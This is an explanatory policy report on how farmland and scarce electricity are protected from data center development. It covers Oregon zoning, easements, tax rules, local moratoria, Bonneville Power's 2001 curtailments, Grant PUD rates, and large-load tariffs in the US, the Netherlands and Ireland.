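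Where and when water is saved matters as much as how much is saved. Restored forest in East Texas does nothing for a well in the Panhandle, where Google is also building, and water saved in winter doesn't help on an August afternoon. Akinade and colleagues found that companies report their "water positive" claims over such broad areas that nobody can tell whether the benefits reach the places and seasons harmed by their water use. They also found no peer-reviewed evidence that AI tools for water utilities, such as leak detection, had offset a nearby data center's water use at full scale.

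The best evidence that a company could pay for real water savings comes from the Imperial Valley, where the buyers could take only the water that the district stopped diverting. A replenishment pledge could work the same way if the company metered the farms' water use before and after, and if the farmers gave up the right to pump what they saved. FOX 7 Austin's account of the Texas projects mentions neither condition.

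## How farmland has been shielded from more profitable uses

Governments have protected farmland by zoning it for farming, paying owners to give up the right to build, or taxing it at a lower rate. Legislators designed most of these tools to limit housing development. Data center companies can pay far more for land than home builders, so they can usually outbid the payments or absorb the loss of a tax break, but a prohibition on building stops them for as long as officials keep it in place.

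### Zoning by soil in Oregon

Since 1973, Oregon has required its cities to draw an urban growth boundary around the land they expect to need over the next 20 years. Counties had to put the farmland outside these boundaries into "exclusive farm use" zones, which prohibit most non-farm building. According to the State of Oregon's *Farmland Protection*, the zones also set large minimum lot sizes to stop owners from dividing farms into parcels too small for commercial farming.

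Oregon identifies farmland mainly by soil quality. Officials chose this test because market trends shouldn't settle a long-term decision, according to the State of Oregon's *Oregon Farm & Forest Land Use Report* (2024). Even a high offer from a developer therefore doesn't make a field eligible for building. The county has to change the zoning or the city has to expand its boundary, and either step must satisfy state rules.

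Oregon counties had zoned about 16.1 million acres for farming by 1986 and have since removed just over 43,000 acres, or less than 0.3%, from those zones. Farmland can be lost without being rezoned, however, because Oregon still allows some houses in farm zones. Multnomah County cites American Farmland Trust's estimate that low-density housing accounted for roughly half of the farmland Oregon lost between 2001 and 2016, some of it on land still zoned for farms.

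Kline and Alig (1999), in *Does land use planning slow the conversion of forest and farm lands?*, compared western Oregon with western Washington before and after Oregon's land use planning program began. They found that the program had concentrated building inside the growth boundaries, but they couldn't tell whether it had made building in the farm zones less likely. Oliver and Gray (2015), in *A bird's-eye view*, summarize later research that found Oregon's laws controlled wholesale conversion better than Washington's looser ones, though neither state's laws affected the spread of scattered houses. Building a data center campus is wholesale conversion, which farm zoning has controlled better than scattered housing.

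Data centers are now testing Oregon's farmland protections. *Data Center Development Trends in Oregon* (Bateman, Greene and McIlvaine, 2026) reports that local governments in eastern and central Oregon want about 9,100 acres for data centers. Using about 6,500 of those acres would require expanding urban growth boundaries or rezoning rural land. If all 6,500 came from farm zones, they would equal 15% of all the land those zones lost between 1987 and 2023. Since 2020, data centers have also accounted for about two thirds of the land that cities have added, or plan to add, to their growth boundaries for industry.

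Some counties offset the loss of farmland by rezoning other land for farming. Morrow County rezoned 274 acres from farming to industry for a data center and moved other land from an industrial zone into a farm zone, according to the State of Oregon (2026). In a slide presentation, McIlvaine (2026), who works for the state planning department, calls such swaps an acceptable outcome. A swap keeps the total acreage in farm zones steady, but it could replace an irrigated field with dry scrub.

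Near Hillsboro, west of Portland, the legislature went further in 2014 and barred a large area of farmland from the growth boundary for 50 years. Twelve years later, a bill proposed adding 373 acres north of the city to the boundary and rezoning about 1,400 more for industry over the following decades. Its sponsor dropped it in March 2026 after residents and farmers objected (Figueroa, 2026, *Hillsboro will not get more industrial land for high tech, data centers*). A local farmer, Aaron Nichols, had told senators that speculators were already "pricing farmers out" (OPB, 2026, *Oregon senators court tech development near Hillsboro over farm group objections*). Protection makes a sale to a developer less likely, but the price falls to farm value only if buyers believe the protection will last.

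### British Columbia's reserve

British Columbia also acted in 1973, after a wave of building on its scarce flat land. It placed about 4.7 million hectares, roughly 5% of the province, in an Agricultural Land Reserve, where an independent commission decides whether anyone may subdivide land or use it for something other than farming. The reserve is still about the same size, but the commission has released good land near the southern cities and added land in the north, where the growing season is shorter.

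For decades, any owner of land in British Columbia's Agricultural Land Reserve could ask the province's Agricultural Land Commission to release it, so buyers could pay extra in the hope of a favorable decision. Since 2020 only governments, including those of First Nations, have been able to apply. Farm zoning can keep out factories and still leave land too expensive for new farmers. Prices near Vancouver rose far above what farm income could support, partly because wealthy buyers wanted country estates. In 2019 the province limited new houses in the reserve to 500 square meters.

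### Buying the right to build

A government or land trust can pay a farmland owner to give up the right to develop the land, instead of forbidding development. The owner signs an easement, a permanent deed restriction that binds every later owner, but can still farm, sell or bequeath the land. An appraiser usually sets the price as the difference between the land's market value with and without the restriction.

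Mervin Raudabaugh, a Pennsylvania farmer, refused $60,000 an acre from data center developers and protected his 261 acres by selling the development rights to the Lancaster Farmland Trust. The trust paid him just under $2 million in December 2025, or about $7,600 an acre, according to Ma (2026), in *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*. If the land is worth $15,000 an acre for farming, he ended up with land and cash worth about $5.9 million, nearly $10 million less than the developers offered. He told a television station that it "wasn't so much the economic end of it," and that he didn't want to see his two farms destroyed.

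Few owners could afford to do the same, and no trust could rely on it. The table shows the full price of development rights under the earlier formula, in which buyers pay for the chance of a later sale to a developer. It again assumes a farm value of $15,000 and a developer's price of $60,000.

| Chance of a sale to a developer | Market price per acre | Cost of development rights per acre | Acres that $100 million protects |
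| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | $17,250 | $2,250 | 44,400 |
| 1 in 4 | $26,250 | $11,250 | 8,900 |
| Offer in hand | $60,000 | $45,000 | 2,200 |

If farmland has a 1 in 20 chance of being developed, a trust that protects it early for $2,250 an acre spends $45,000 for each acre it saves from development. It would spend the same if it waited for a developer's offer. Buying early still makes sense for a trust that wants a large unbroken block of farms or thinks buyers are underestimating future demand. It also lowers the price the next farmer pays for the land.

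Easements are voluntary, so they protect farms whose owners want to stay. They can do little against a company that has already picked its site, unless the owner is as stubborn as Raudabaugh. He expects that "only the land that's preserved here is going to be here."

### Taxing a field as a field

Every US state taxes qualifying farmland on its value for farming. In Indiana, that value is set at a base of $2,120 an acre, so an owner taxed at 2% pays about $42 an acre. If the assessor used a developer's price of $60,000, the bill would be $1,200, more than an acre's corn crop is likely to sell for this year. Without the tax break, a data center boom could raise taxes enough to force out farmers who had refused to sell.

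The tax break for farmland gives owners no reason to turn down an offer, and it goes to investors as well as farmers. Someone who buys a field to resell to a data center company can rent it to a corn grower in the meantime and pay the lower tax.

Some states therefore collect part of the tax savings when the land use changes. Pennsylvania charges seven years of back taxes plus interest. In the example above, that would be about $8,100 an acre before interest, or $6.5 million on an 800-acre site. Such a bill might lead a home builder to look elsewhere, but it would add about 0.3% to the cost of a data center that takes at least $2.3 billion to build.

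### Hundreds of local pauses

American towns and counties have used their zoning powers against data centers faster than states have. Chang counted more than 300 bans and moratoria passed between 2023 and June 2026 (*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026). By October, nearly 500 communities had one (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). Nearly a third of Indiana's counties had moved to restrict data centers by July (Inside INdiana Business, *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers*, 2026). Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, and 46 of the results favored tighter control (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026).

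Most of these measures are pauses while officials write standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Woodford County passed Kentucky's first permanent ban in September (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*). In the same week, Prince William County, Virginia, moved to end "by-right" development, which lets a company build without a public vote where the zoning already allows it.

In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the grid. New York has few data centers, as Izaguirre (2026) notes in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, so the order had little effect on the industry.

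The pauses have also delayed few projects elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, checked projects individually and expected delays to three, which account for about 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in places with moratoria (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Most of the rest already had legal protection or wouldn't need the blocked approval until the pause had ended. For example, Hillsboro's 120-day pause exempts every project that has already applied for land-use approval (OPB's *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (2026)). The audit leaves out projects that were never proposed because companies expected a refusal, so it probably understates the effect on where companies build.

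### Whether refusal saves the field

Linn County, Iowa, shows how a project can get around a strict rule. In February 2026 its supervisors unanimously adopted an ordinance for large data centers that applies only outside the cities. Developers must complete a water study, sign a water-use agreement and stay at least 1,000 feet from land zoned for homes (Inside Climate News' *Facing Its Third Data Center, an Iowa County Rolls Out Extensive Zoning Rules*). The county can still refuse a project that meets every condition (Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center ordinance gets final approval*).

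Nobody had applied under the ordinance by July, when Linn County's supervisors voted 2–1 to suspend new applications for 18 months. Google had proposed a rural site near the small city of Palo, then asked Palo to annex it, which would remove the site from the county's zoning. The dissenting supervisor, Sami Scheetz, argued that the moratorium would push projects toward places with weaker rules (Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved* (2026)). Brandy Meisheid, who proposed it, answered that the county couldn't judge a dozen or more projects without a regional water study, which would take about 17 months. Both arguments have merit, but annexation means that the same rural land could become a data center with or without the moratorium.

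Counties in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Virginia have refused to rezone particular tracts, which gives neighboring farmers more certainty than a pause does. Whether a refusal preserves farmland nationally depends on where the company builds instead. If a company that loses a 500-acre cornfield moves to another cornfield of the same size, the refusal preserves no cropland. Janosov found that about 60% of the land under large campuses had been cropland, so a move to an average 500-acre site would take about 300 acres of cropland and the refusal would preserve about 200.

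City restrictions on data centers could even lead to the loss of farmland, because a company that can't build on an old industrial site in a city may well choose a field outside it. In *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, Tilton (2026) found that only a quarter of nearly 700 local restrictions, including proposals and zoning changes, were in rural areas, where developers plan two thirds of new data centers. This is partly because cities have dealt with data centers for longer.

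Statewide rules make it harder for data center developers to avoid restrictions by moving to a nearby site. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) report in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that Texas stopped issuing state environmental permits to data centers in September 2026, and that in October Oregon froze air and water permits for them until July 2027. They consider a long Texas freeze the biggest risk to national construction, since the state should supply close to 30% of the capacity added in 2028. Both freezes are temporary, and neither distinguishes farmland from other land.

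### The Dutch limit

The Netherlands has a national rule on where hyperscale data centers can be built. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a town on reclaimed land east of Amsterdam, approved a Meta data center on 166 hectares (410 acres) of farmland. Opponents objected to losing good soil and to how much renewable electricity the site would use. The national government froze permits for new hyperscale sites in February 2022. A local party that opposed the project won the town's elections in March, and Meta gave up the plan that summer.

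The government then made the restriction permanent. The rule bars data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 megawatts, except in designated areas at Eemshaven and Middenmeer, in the north. Companies can still build elsewhere if the data center is below either threshold. Middenmeer is in a farming area where growers had already objected to Microsoft's water use. The rule therefore concentrates the conflict there while sparing most other Dutch farmland.

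The rule doesn't apply abroad. In the month it paused the Zeewolde project, Meta announced a large data center at Talavera de la Reina, in a dry farming region of Spain. There is no evidence that the Spanish project replaced the Dutch one, but a company that serves all of Europe can choose among many countries for its sites.

### What owners, towns and home buyers lose

Farm zoning prevents owners from selling at a developer's price, usually without compensating them. In 2004, Oregon voters approved Measure 37, which required governments to compensate owners for value lost to land-use rules. Kline (2005) notes in *Predicted Future Forest- and Farmland Development in Western Oregon* that many planners thought the cost made compensation virtually impossible. Governments mostly waived the rules instead of paying, and in 2007 voters limited the waivers to a small number of houses for most claimants.

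Defenders of zoning reply that anyone who bought after the rules took effect paid a lower price because of them. Much of a field's value to a data center also comes from the power line beside it, which other customers helped pay for. The argument for compensation is stronger when a county changes the rules after an offer arrives, or when an older farmer has owned the land since before it was zoned and was counting on selling it to retire. At $45,000 an acre, compensating the owners of the 6,500 acres in Oregon would cost about $290 million.

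Towns that refuse data centers can also lose a lot of tax revenue, as Loudoun County's budget shows, but the amount depends on the tax terms they would have offered. In Hillsboro, opposition grew in the spring of 2026, when residents learned that technology companies had secured decades of property tax breaks. A county that would have waived most of the tax loses mainly construction work and a small number of permanent jobs by refusing.

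Limits on building can raise house prices, though economists disagree about how much of the high cost of homes in Portland or Vancouver comes from protecting farmland and how much from rules against apartments. Oregon requires cities to plan for 20 years of growth, and since 2019 it has required all but the smallest cities to allow duplexes where they allow single houses. A restriction that applies only to data centers does not reduce the land available for homes. Near a city it may increase it, because home builders no longer have to bid against companies that can pay $60,000 an acre.

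## How scarce electricity has been shared between farms and industry

Farm zoning can keep a data center off a field, but the data center may still draw on the same power supply as the field's irrigation pumps. In the Pacific Northwest, farmers and heavy industry have shared power from the Columbia River's dams since the 1930s. Aluminum smelters there once used about 3,150 megawatts, more than Oracle plans to use at Project Jupiter. When power ran short in 2001, utilities paid both smelters and farmers to switch off.

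### Who had first claim on the dams

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells the power from the Columbia's federal dams. Under a 1937 law that is still in the U.S. Code, it must give "preference and priority" to public bodies and cooperatives, with "domestic and rural consumers" particularly in mind.

Farmers get this priority only if they buy their power from a cooperative or a public utility district, rather than from a private company such as Idaho Power. Congress narrowed the price gap in 1980, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning agency for four states. Bonneville began trading its cheap power for the private companies' expensive power, so that homes and small farms across the region would pay about the same. Industrial customers covered the cost.

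Bonneville's first administrator, J.D. Ross, didn't want smelters because they used a lot of power and employed few people, an objection people now raise against data centers. But Congress complained about the agency's low revenue, and in December 1939, months after Ross died, Bonneville signed a contract with the aluminum company Alcoa. The industry grew to ten smelters with about 11,000 workers, or 3.5 jobs per megawatt.

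Industrial customers brought in a quarter of the Bonneville Power Administration's revenue in 1992 and accepted brief power cuts when a power plant failed, according to the agency's *Learn the intertwined history of BPA and direct service industries* (2024). But a 1980 law barred Bonneville from taking on new industrial customers. Only a paper mill remains, and the power the others used now goes mostly to public utilities.

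Data centers that buy from those utilities face another rule from 1980, which Bonneville Power Administration's *New large single load* (2020) explains. A site loses the cheap federal rate and pays for new power instead if its demand grows by 10 megawatts or more within 12 months. Congress wanted to stop companies from moving to the region for its cheap electricity. Sites that grow more slowly keep the cheap rate, so a data center that added 9 megawatts a year could reach 45 megawatts in five years without paying more.

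### Paying smelters and farmers to switch off

As market prices rose in 2000, utilities returned to Bonneville, which promised its customers about 3,300 megawatts more than its own plants could reliably supply. A drought then cut the region's hydropower to almost 4,000 megawatts below its level in an average year, and California, which usually sends power north in winter, had none to spare. Over four days in January 2001, the daily market price rose from $175 to $450 per megawatt-hour, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers (2002). Bonneville had been charging public utilities about $22 per megawatt-hour.

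Bonneville therefore paid industrial customers, mostly smelters, to use less electricity. Idaho Power made a similar offer to irrigators. The prices below are based on the assumption that the industrial cuts ran from February through September.

| Who cut back in 2001 | Amount | Payment | Price per megawatt-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several industrial customers | 543 megawatts | $498 million | $160 |
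| Industrial customers with resale rights | 215 megawatts | $364 million | $290 |
| Idaho Power's irrigators | 500 million kilowatt-hours | $75 million | $150 |

The companies that got the most money had contracts that let them resell federal power on the open market. Hanners (2020), a former smelter electrician who wrote a history of the plant at Columbia Falls, Montana, reports that the plant had about 345 megawatts to sell at prices of up to $500 per megawatt-hour. One week of sales at the top price would nearly have covered the roughly $30 million it needed to pay its employees through 2001. Reynolds Metals had no resale rights, and Bonneville bought out its 420 megawatts cheaply, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BPA buys back 420 Mw from smelter*.

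Bonneville also paid to keep thousands of idle smelter workers on full wages for six months to two years, according to a review of its own mistakes (Bonneville Power Administration, 2003). The payments only delayed the job losses. Aluminum prices were low, competitors abroad had newer plants, and the industry never recovered.

Bonneville Power Administration's *Annual Report for 2001* credits the cuts with saving about 25,000 jobs across the region by holding a rate increase to 46% instead of 250%. The agency produced the jobs figure itself and had every reason to present the year as a success, but avoiding a 250% increase must have kept some employers in business.

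About 400 Idaho farmers agreed to stop pumping water to nearly 150,000 acres, almost 7% of the irrigated land in the counties that Idaho Power served. They received about $485 an acre, more than their crops would have earned even in a good year. Farmers still grew something on between a fifth and a half of that land, using rain, less water or diesel pumps. They moved potatoes and sugar beets to fields outside the program, so the program hardly changed the acreage of those crops. Hay became more expensive locally because buyers had to truck it in.

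Farmhands lost work and farm suppliers lost business, and the program seems to have paid them nothing comparable to the smelter workers' wages. By June the market price had fallen to between $20 and $40, but Idaho Power's customers were still paying $150 for the power. The cuts had helped lower the price, though nobody can say by how much.

Irrigation in the Pacific Northwest uses electricity for pumping and also reduces generation, because water that goes to a field no longer runs through the turbines downstream. Northwest Power and Conservation Council (2018) estimates that each thousand acre-feet left in the river at Grand Coulee Dam generates 1,026 megawatt-hours there and at the dams below it. If an acre takes three acre-feet, that water could generate about $170 of electricity at the council's price of $55 per megawatt-hour. At $300, which forecasters expected for May 2001, the electricity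 would be worth about $920, more than an acre of corn would sell for at USDA's current forecast. A power shortage can therefore lead to competition for farmers' water, and the Bonneville Power Administration leased some water from farmers in 2001.

The Northwest was late to negotiate cuts in electricity use, and they made little difference until more than seven months after prices had soared, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Bonneville's promise to supply 3,300 extra megawatts added about $3.9 billion to its costs over five years. Bankrupt or insolvent companies, including smelters and California's power markets, owed Bonneville more than $100 million. Its other customers had to cover these costs, and by 2003 some irrigators faced shutting down their pumps.

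The Bonneville Power Administration's *2026 Pacific Northwest Loads and Resources Study* (2026) projects that the region will have a surplus of up to 337 megawatts in 2027 but a shortfall of 3,514 megawatts by 2036 in a dry year, mainly because customers will use more power.

### How Grant County ranks its customers

Grant County, in central Washington, owns two Columbia River dams through its public utility, Grant PUD. Cheap power attracted data centers to the town of Quincy. ProPublica reports that the county could meet its own needs and sell the surplus until data centers used up much of it. The dams produce about 750 megawatts on average, according to the Columbia Basin Herald. Sales figures from Grant PUD (2024) work out to an average of 680 megawatts for all the county's customers.

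Grant PUD's commissioners voted unanimously in December 2025 to reserve the cheapest power, from the dams, for "core customers" (homes, small businesses and farms). The utility's *New rate-setting policy* confirms this and adds that the largest users will pay most of the cost of the extra power they need. Core customers use only about 225 megawatts on average, which the dams can easily supply. Schweizer (2025), in *Grant PUD examining rate structure changes again*, reports that industry can buy any leftover cheap power.

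New rates took effect in April 2026. The average prices below are each group's 2024 payments divided by the electricity it used, and the increases come from Grant PUD's *Rates & Fees*.

| Customers | Share of sales | Average price per kilowatt-hour | 2026 increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homes | 15% | 5.6 cents | 3.4% |
| Irrigation | 10% | 4.8 cents | 2.7% |
| Large industry, including data centers | 45% | 4.6 cents | 8.1% |
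| Food processing | 5% | 3.2 cents | 9.2% |

Irrigators had been paying slightly more per kilowatt-hour than the largest industrial users, although pumps that run only in summer also cost more to serve. The utility plans to raise rates by an average of 3.5% a year for core customers and 9.5% a year for everyone else. After ten years, irrigators would pay about 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and large industry 11.4 cents.

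Chuck Sutton, who heads a local industrial alliance, told the Columbia Basin Herald that the policy could have the opposite of its intended effect. If he means that customers will leave, the warning applies more to potato processors than to data centers. For an AI campus as expensive as Project Jupiter, the extra 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $600 million a year per gigawatt, compared with $66 billion to build it. A food processor is much less able to absorb a price that more than doubles. Grant County protects irrigation but not the factories that buy the crops. A new "ag services" rate also gives some other farm uses, such as livestock barns, the smaller increases.

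If a data center closed, its share of the dams' power would go back to other customers, as the smelters' share did. The utility would still have any expensive power it had bought for the data center, and under the new policy the remaining industrial customers, including food processors, would probably pay for most of it. The ranking is used to set prices, not to choose who loses power in a blackout.

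### Billing for power that nobody uses

A large-load tariff is meant to make a data center pay for the capacity it reserves even if it never opens. One of the best-known belongs to AEP Ohio, a utility owned by American Electric Power, and the state regulator approved it in July 2025 over the objections of many data center companies. According to the law firm Vorys, the tariff covers new data center loads above 25 megawatts and sets a minimum charge of up to 85% of the capacity a customer has reserved, compared with 65% before. At the 85% minimum, a company that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85. The tariff also requires collateral, which the utility can keep if the customer fails to pay, and charges a fee for leaving early.

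Before the tariff, data centers had asked AEP Ohio for more than 30 gigawatts, about three times the peak demand of all its existing customers. By February 2026 they had signed for 5.6 gigawatts under the new terms (New Project Media, *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*). The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the original figure was inflated (Evans, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). The tariff could still have caused the drop, by driving away the speculative requests that had inflated the figure.

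The tariff's effect on false demand is clearer than the protection it offers if a data center fails, because no big customer has yet tested the exit terms. The tariff also came late. AEP Ohio's data center contracts total nearly 18 gigawatts, and companies probably signed for about two thirds of that capacity under older terms.

Contract terms at American Electric Power can run to 12 years or more, depending on the state (AEP (2025)), but utilities recover the cost of power lines over 20 to 40 years. If a data center paid the 85% minimum for 12 years and then left, it would have covered about a quarter of the cost of a line with a 40-year life, ignoring interest. The exit fee or another customer would have to cover the rest. Minimum bills for wires also don't stop forecasts of data center demand from raising the price of generating capacity in a regional auction.

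Alcoa's contract with the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, had a similar clause. After Alcoa idled its Wenatchee smelter, it would owe the utility $67 million if the plant hadn't restarted by June 2017. A month before the deadline, the utility accepted $7.3 million to give the company more time. A local utility may be reluctant to collect the full amount when the community hopes to get its jobs back.

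Rules for large loads could also apply to farms if regulators set the threshold too low. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) defines a large energy user as one that consumes 500,000 kilowatt-hours a year. A 500-cow dairy may use that much, while a 100-megawatt data center uses about 1,750 times as much.

### Who loses power first

Texas comes closest to requiring that data centers lose power before farms do. Utility Dive reports that under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, data centers and other large noncritical users must accept cuts when the grid is so short of power that utilities have to disconnect customers. The law also sets up a voluntary program in which users of 75 megawatts or more can reduce demand or switch to backup generators before a shortage becomes that severe. Irrigators are therefore less likely to lose power on an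 August afternoon, but the law doesn't protect farms from high prices in the hours before an emergency.

The law also requires large users to pay for connection studies and share the cost of connecting. In March 2026 the state's regulator published draft standards that would add financial obligations, so that other customers don't pay for lines built for data centers that never arrive (Boldt (2026), in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*).

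Utilities have long paid farmers to cut their electricity use at certain times. In 2004 Idaho Power offered irrigators a credit for shutting off their sprinklers from 4 to 8 p.m. on up to three weekdays a week in summer, according to Potato Grower's *Idaho Irrigators Given Payment Option* (2004). Most crops can tolerate a four-hour delay in watering. When the utility had plenty of power in 2013, it suspended its program and paid farmers about a sixth of the usual rate to stay enrolled (Potato Grower's *ID Irrigators, Utilities Reach Deal* (2013)).

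If every cut were voluntary, farmers would usually be the ones to stop using power. Idaho's irrigators accepted $150 per megawatt-hour to cut their use in 2001. A data center campus that cost $66 billion per gigawatt and had to earn that back in five years would lose about $1,500 for each megawatt-hour it didn't use. A data center with backup generators could leave the grid for little more than the cost of fuel, but one without them would outbid almost any farm. Farmers might be happy to be paid to stop for a few evenings, but if a shortage lasted a whole season, only a mandatory order would make the data center stop so that crops could keep growing.

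Federal rules don't yet set the order in which customers' power is cut. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, told the regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large loads. It suggested defining large loads as new commercial or industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site (FERC, 2026). The commission gave guidance on protecting other customers but did not impose a single national tariff, according to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026).

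PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, is working on "non-firm" service, which would let it cut off a customer when the grid is short of power. The terms were not final in June (Holland & Knight, 2026). If they hold up, farms would benefit because PJM could cut power to data centers on non-firm service before blacking out rural lines. Even companies that build data centers are disputing the terms utilities offer. Microsoft says the agreements for its planned sites in Wisconsin fail to protect other customers, according to Utility Dive.

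### Data centers that bring their own power

Ireland now requires data centers to help supply the grid. Its 2021 rules were so strict that they acted as a moratorium, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. In December 2025 the regulator replaced them with a new policy, under which grid operators assess applications for connections above roughly 10 megawatts. One criterion is whether the data center can provide new generation, on or near its site, that can run when needed. New renewable plants must also generate at least 80% as much electricity as the data center uses each year (DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026)). In a shortage, the data center can run its own generators instead of competing with homes and dairies. If it closes early, the plants can still serve other users. The policy is too new to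 have shown results.

The renewable requirement could increase demand for farmland. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts would need about 700,000 megawatt-hours of new renewable power a year. If all of it came from Irish solar farms producing 11% of their peak output on average, the panels would cover roughly 5,000 acres. Wind farms would take far less land out of farming.

In the United States, a data center that gets its own power by taking over an existing plant, rather than building a new one, leaves the grid with less supply, which everyone else has to replace. In PJM's region, an existing plant can't leave the grid this way until the necessary transmission upgrades are finished, and its owner has to pay for them (JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*).

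In July 2026 Texas's utility regulator ruled that emergency power cuts to a data center can exceed the size of the generator paired with it, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). A 300-megawatt data center beside a 100-megawatt plant could therefore have to cut its use by more than 100 megawatts. If cuts were capped at the generator's size, a small generator could have protected most of a large data center from them.

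A data center campus with its own new power plant and no grid connection would do the most to protect farms from power cuts and unpaid bills, though a gas plant would still compete with fertilizer makers for fuel. The Northwest's experience suggests that private plants protect other customers from bad investments but often arrive too late to relieve a shortage. By 2003 developers had added about 4,000 megawatts there, mostly from gas plants, but prices had already collapsed, and investors took most of the loss. Alcoa and another smelter company had also proposed building gas plants and sharing the power with Bonneville, but the talks broke down over construction costs and the price of the power.
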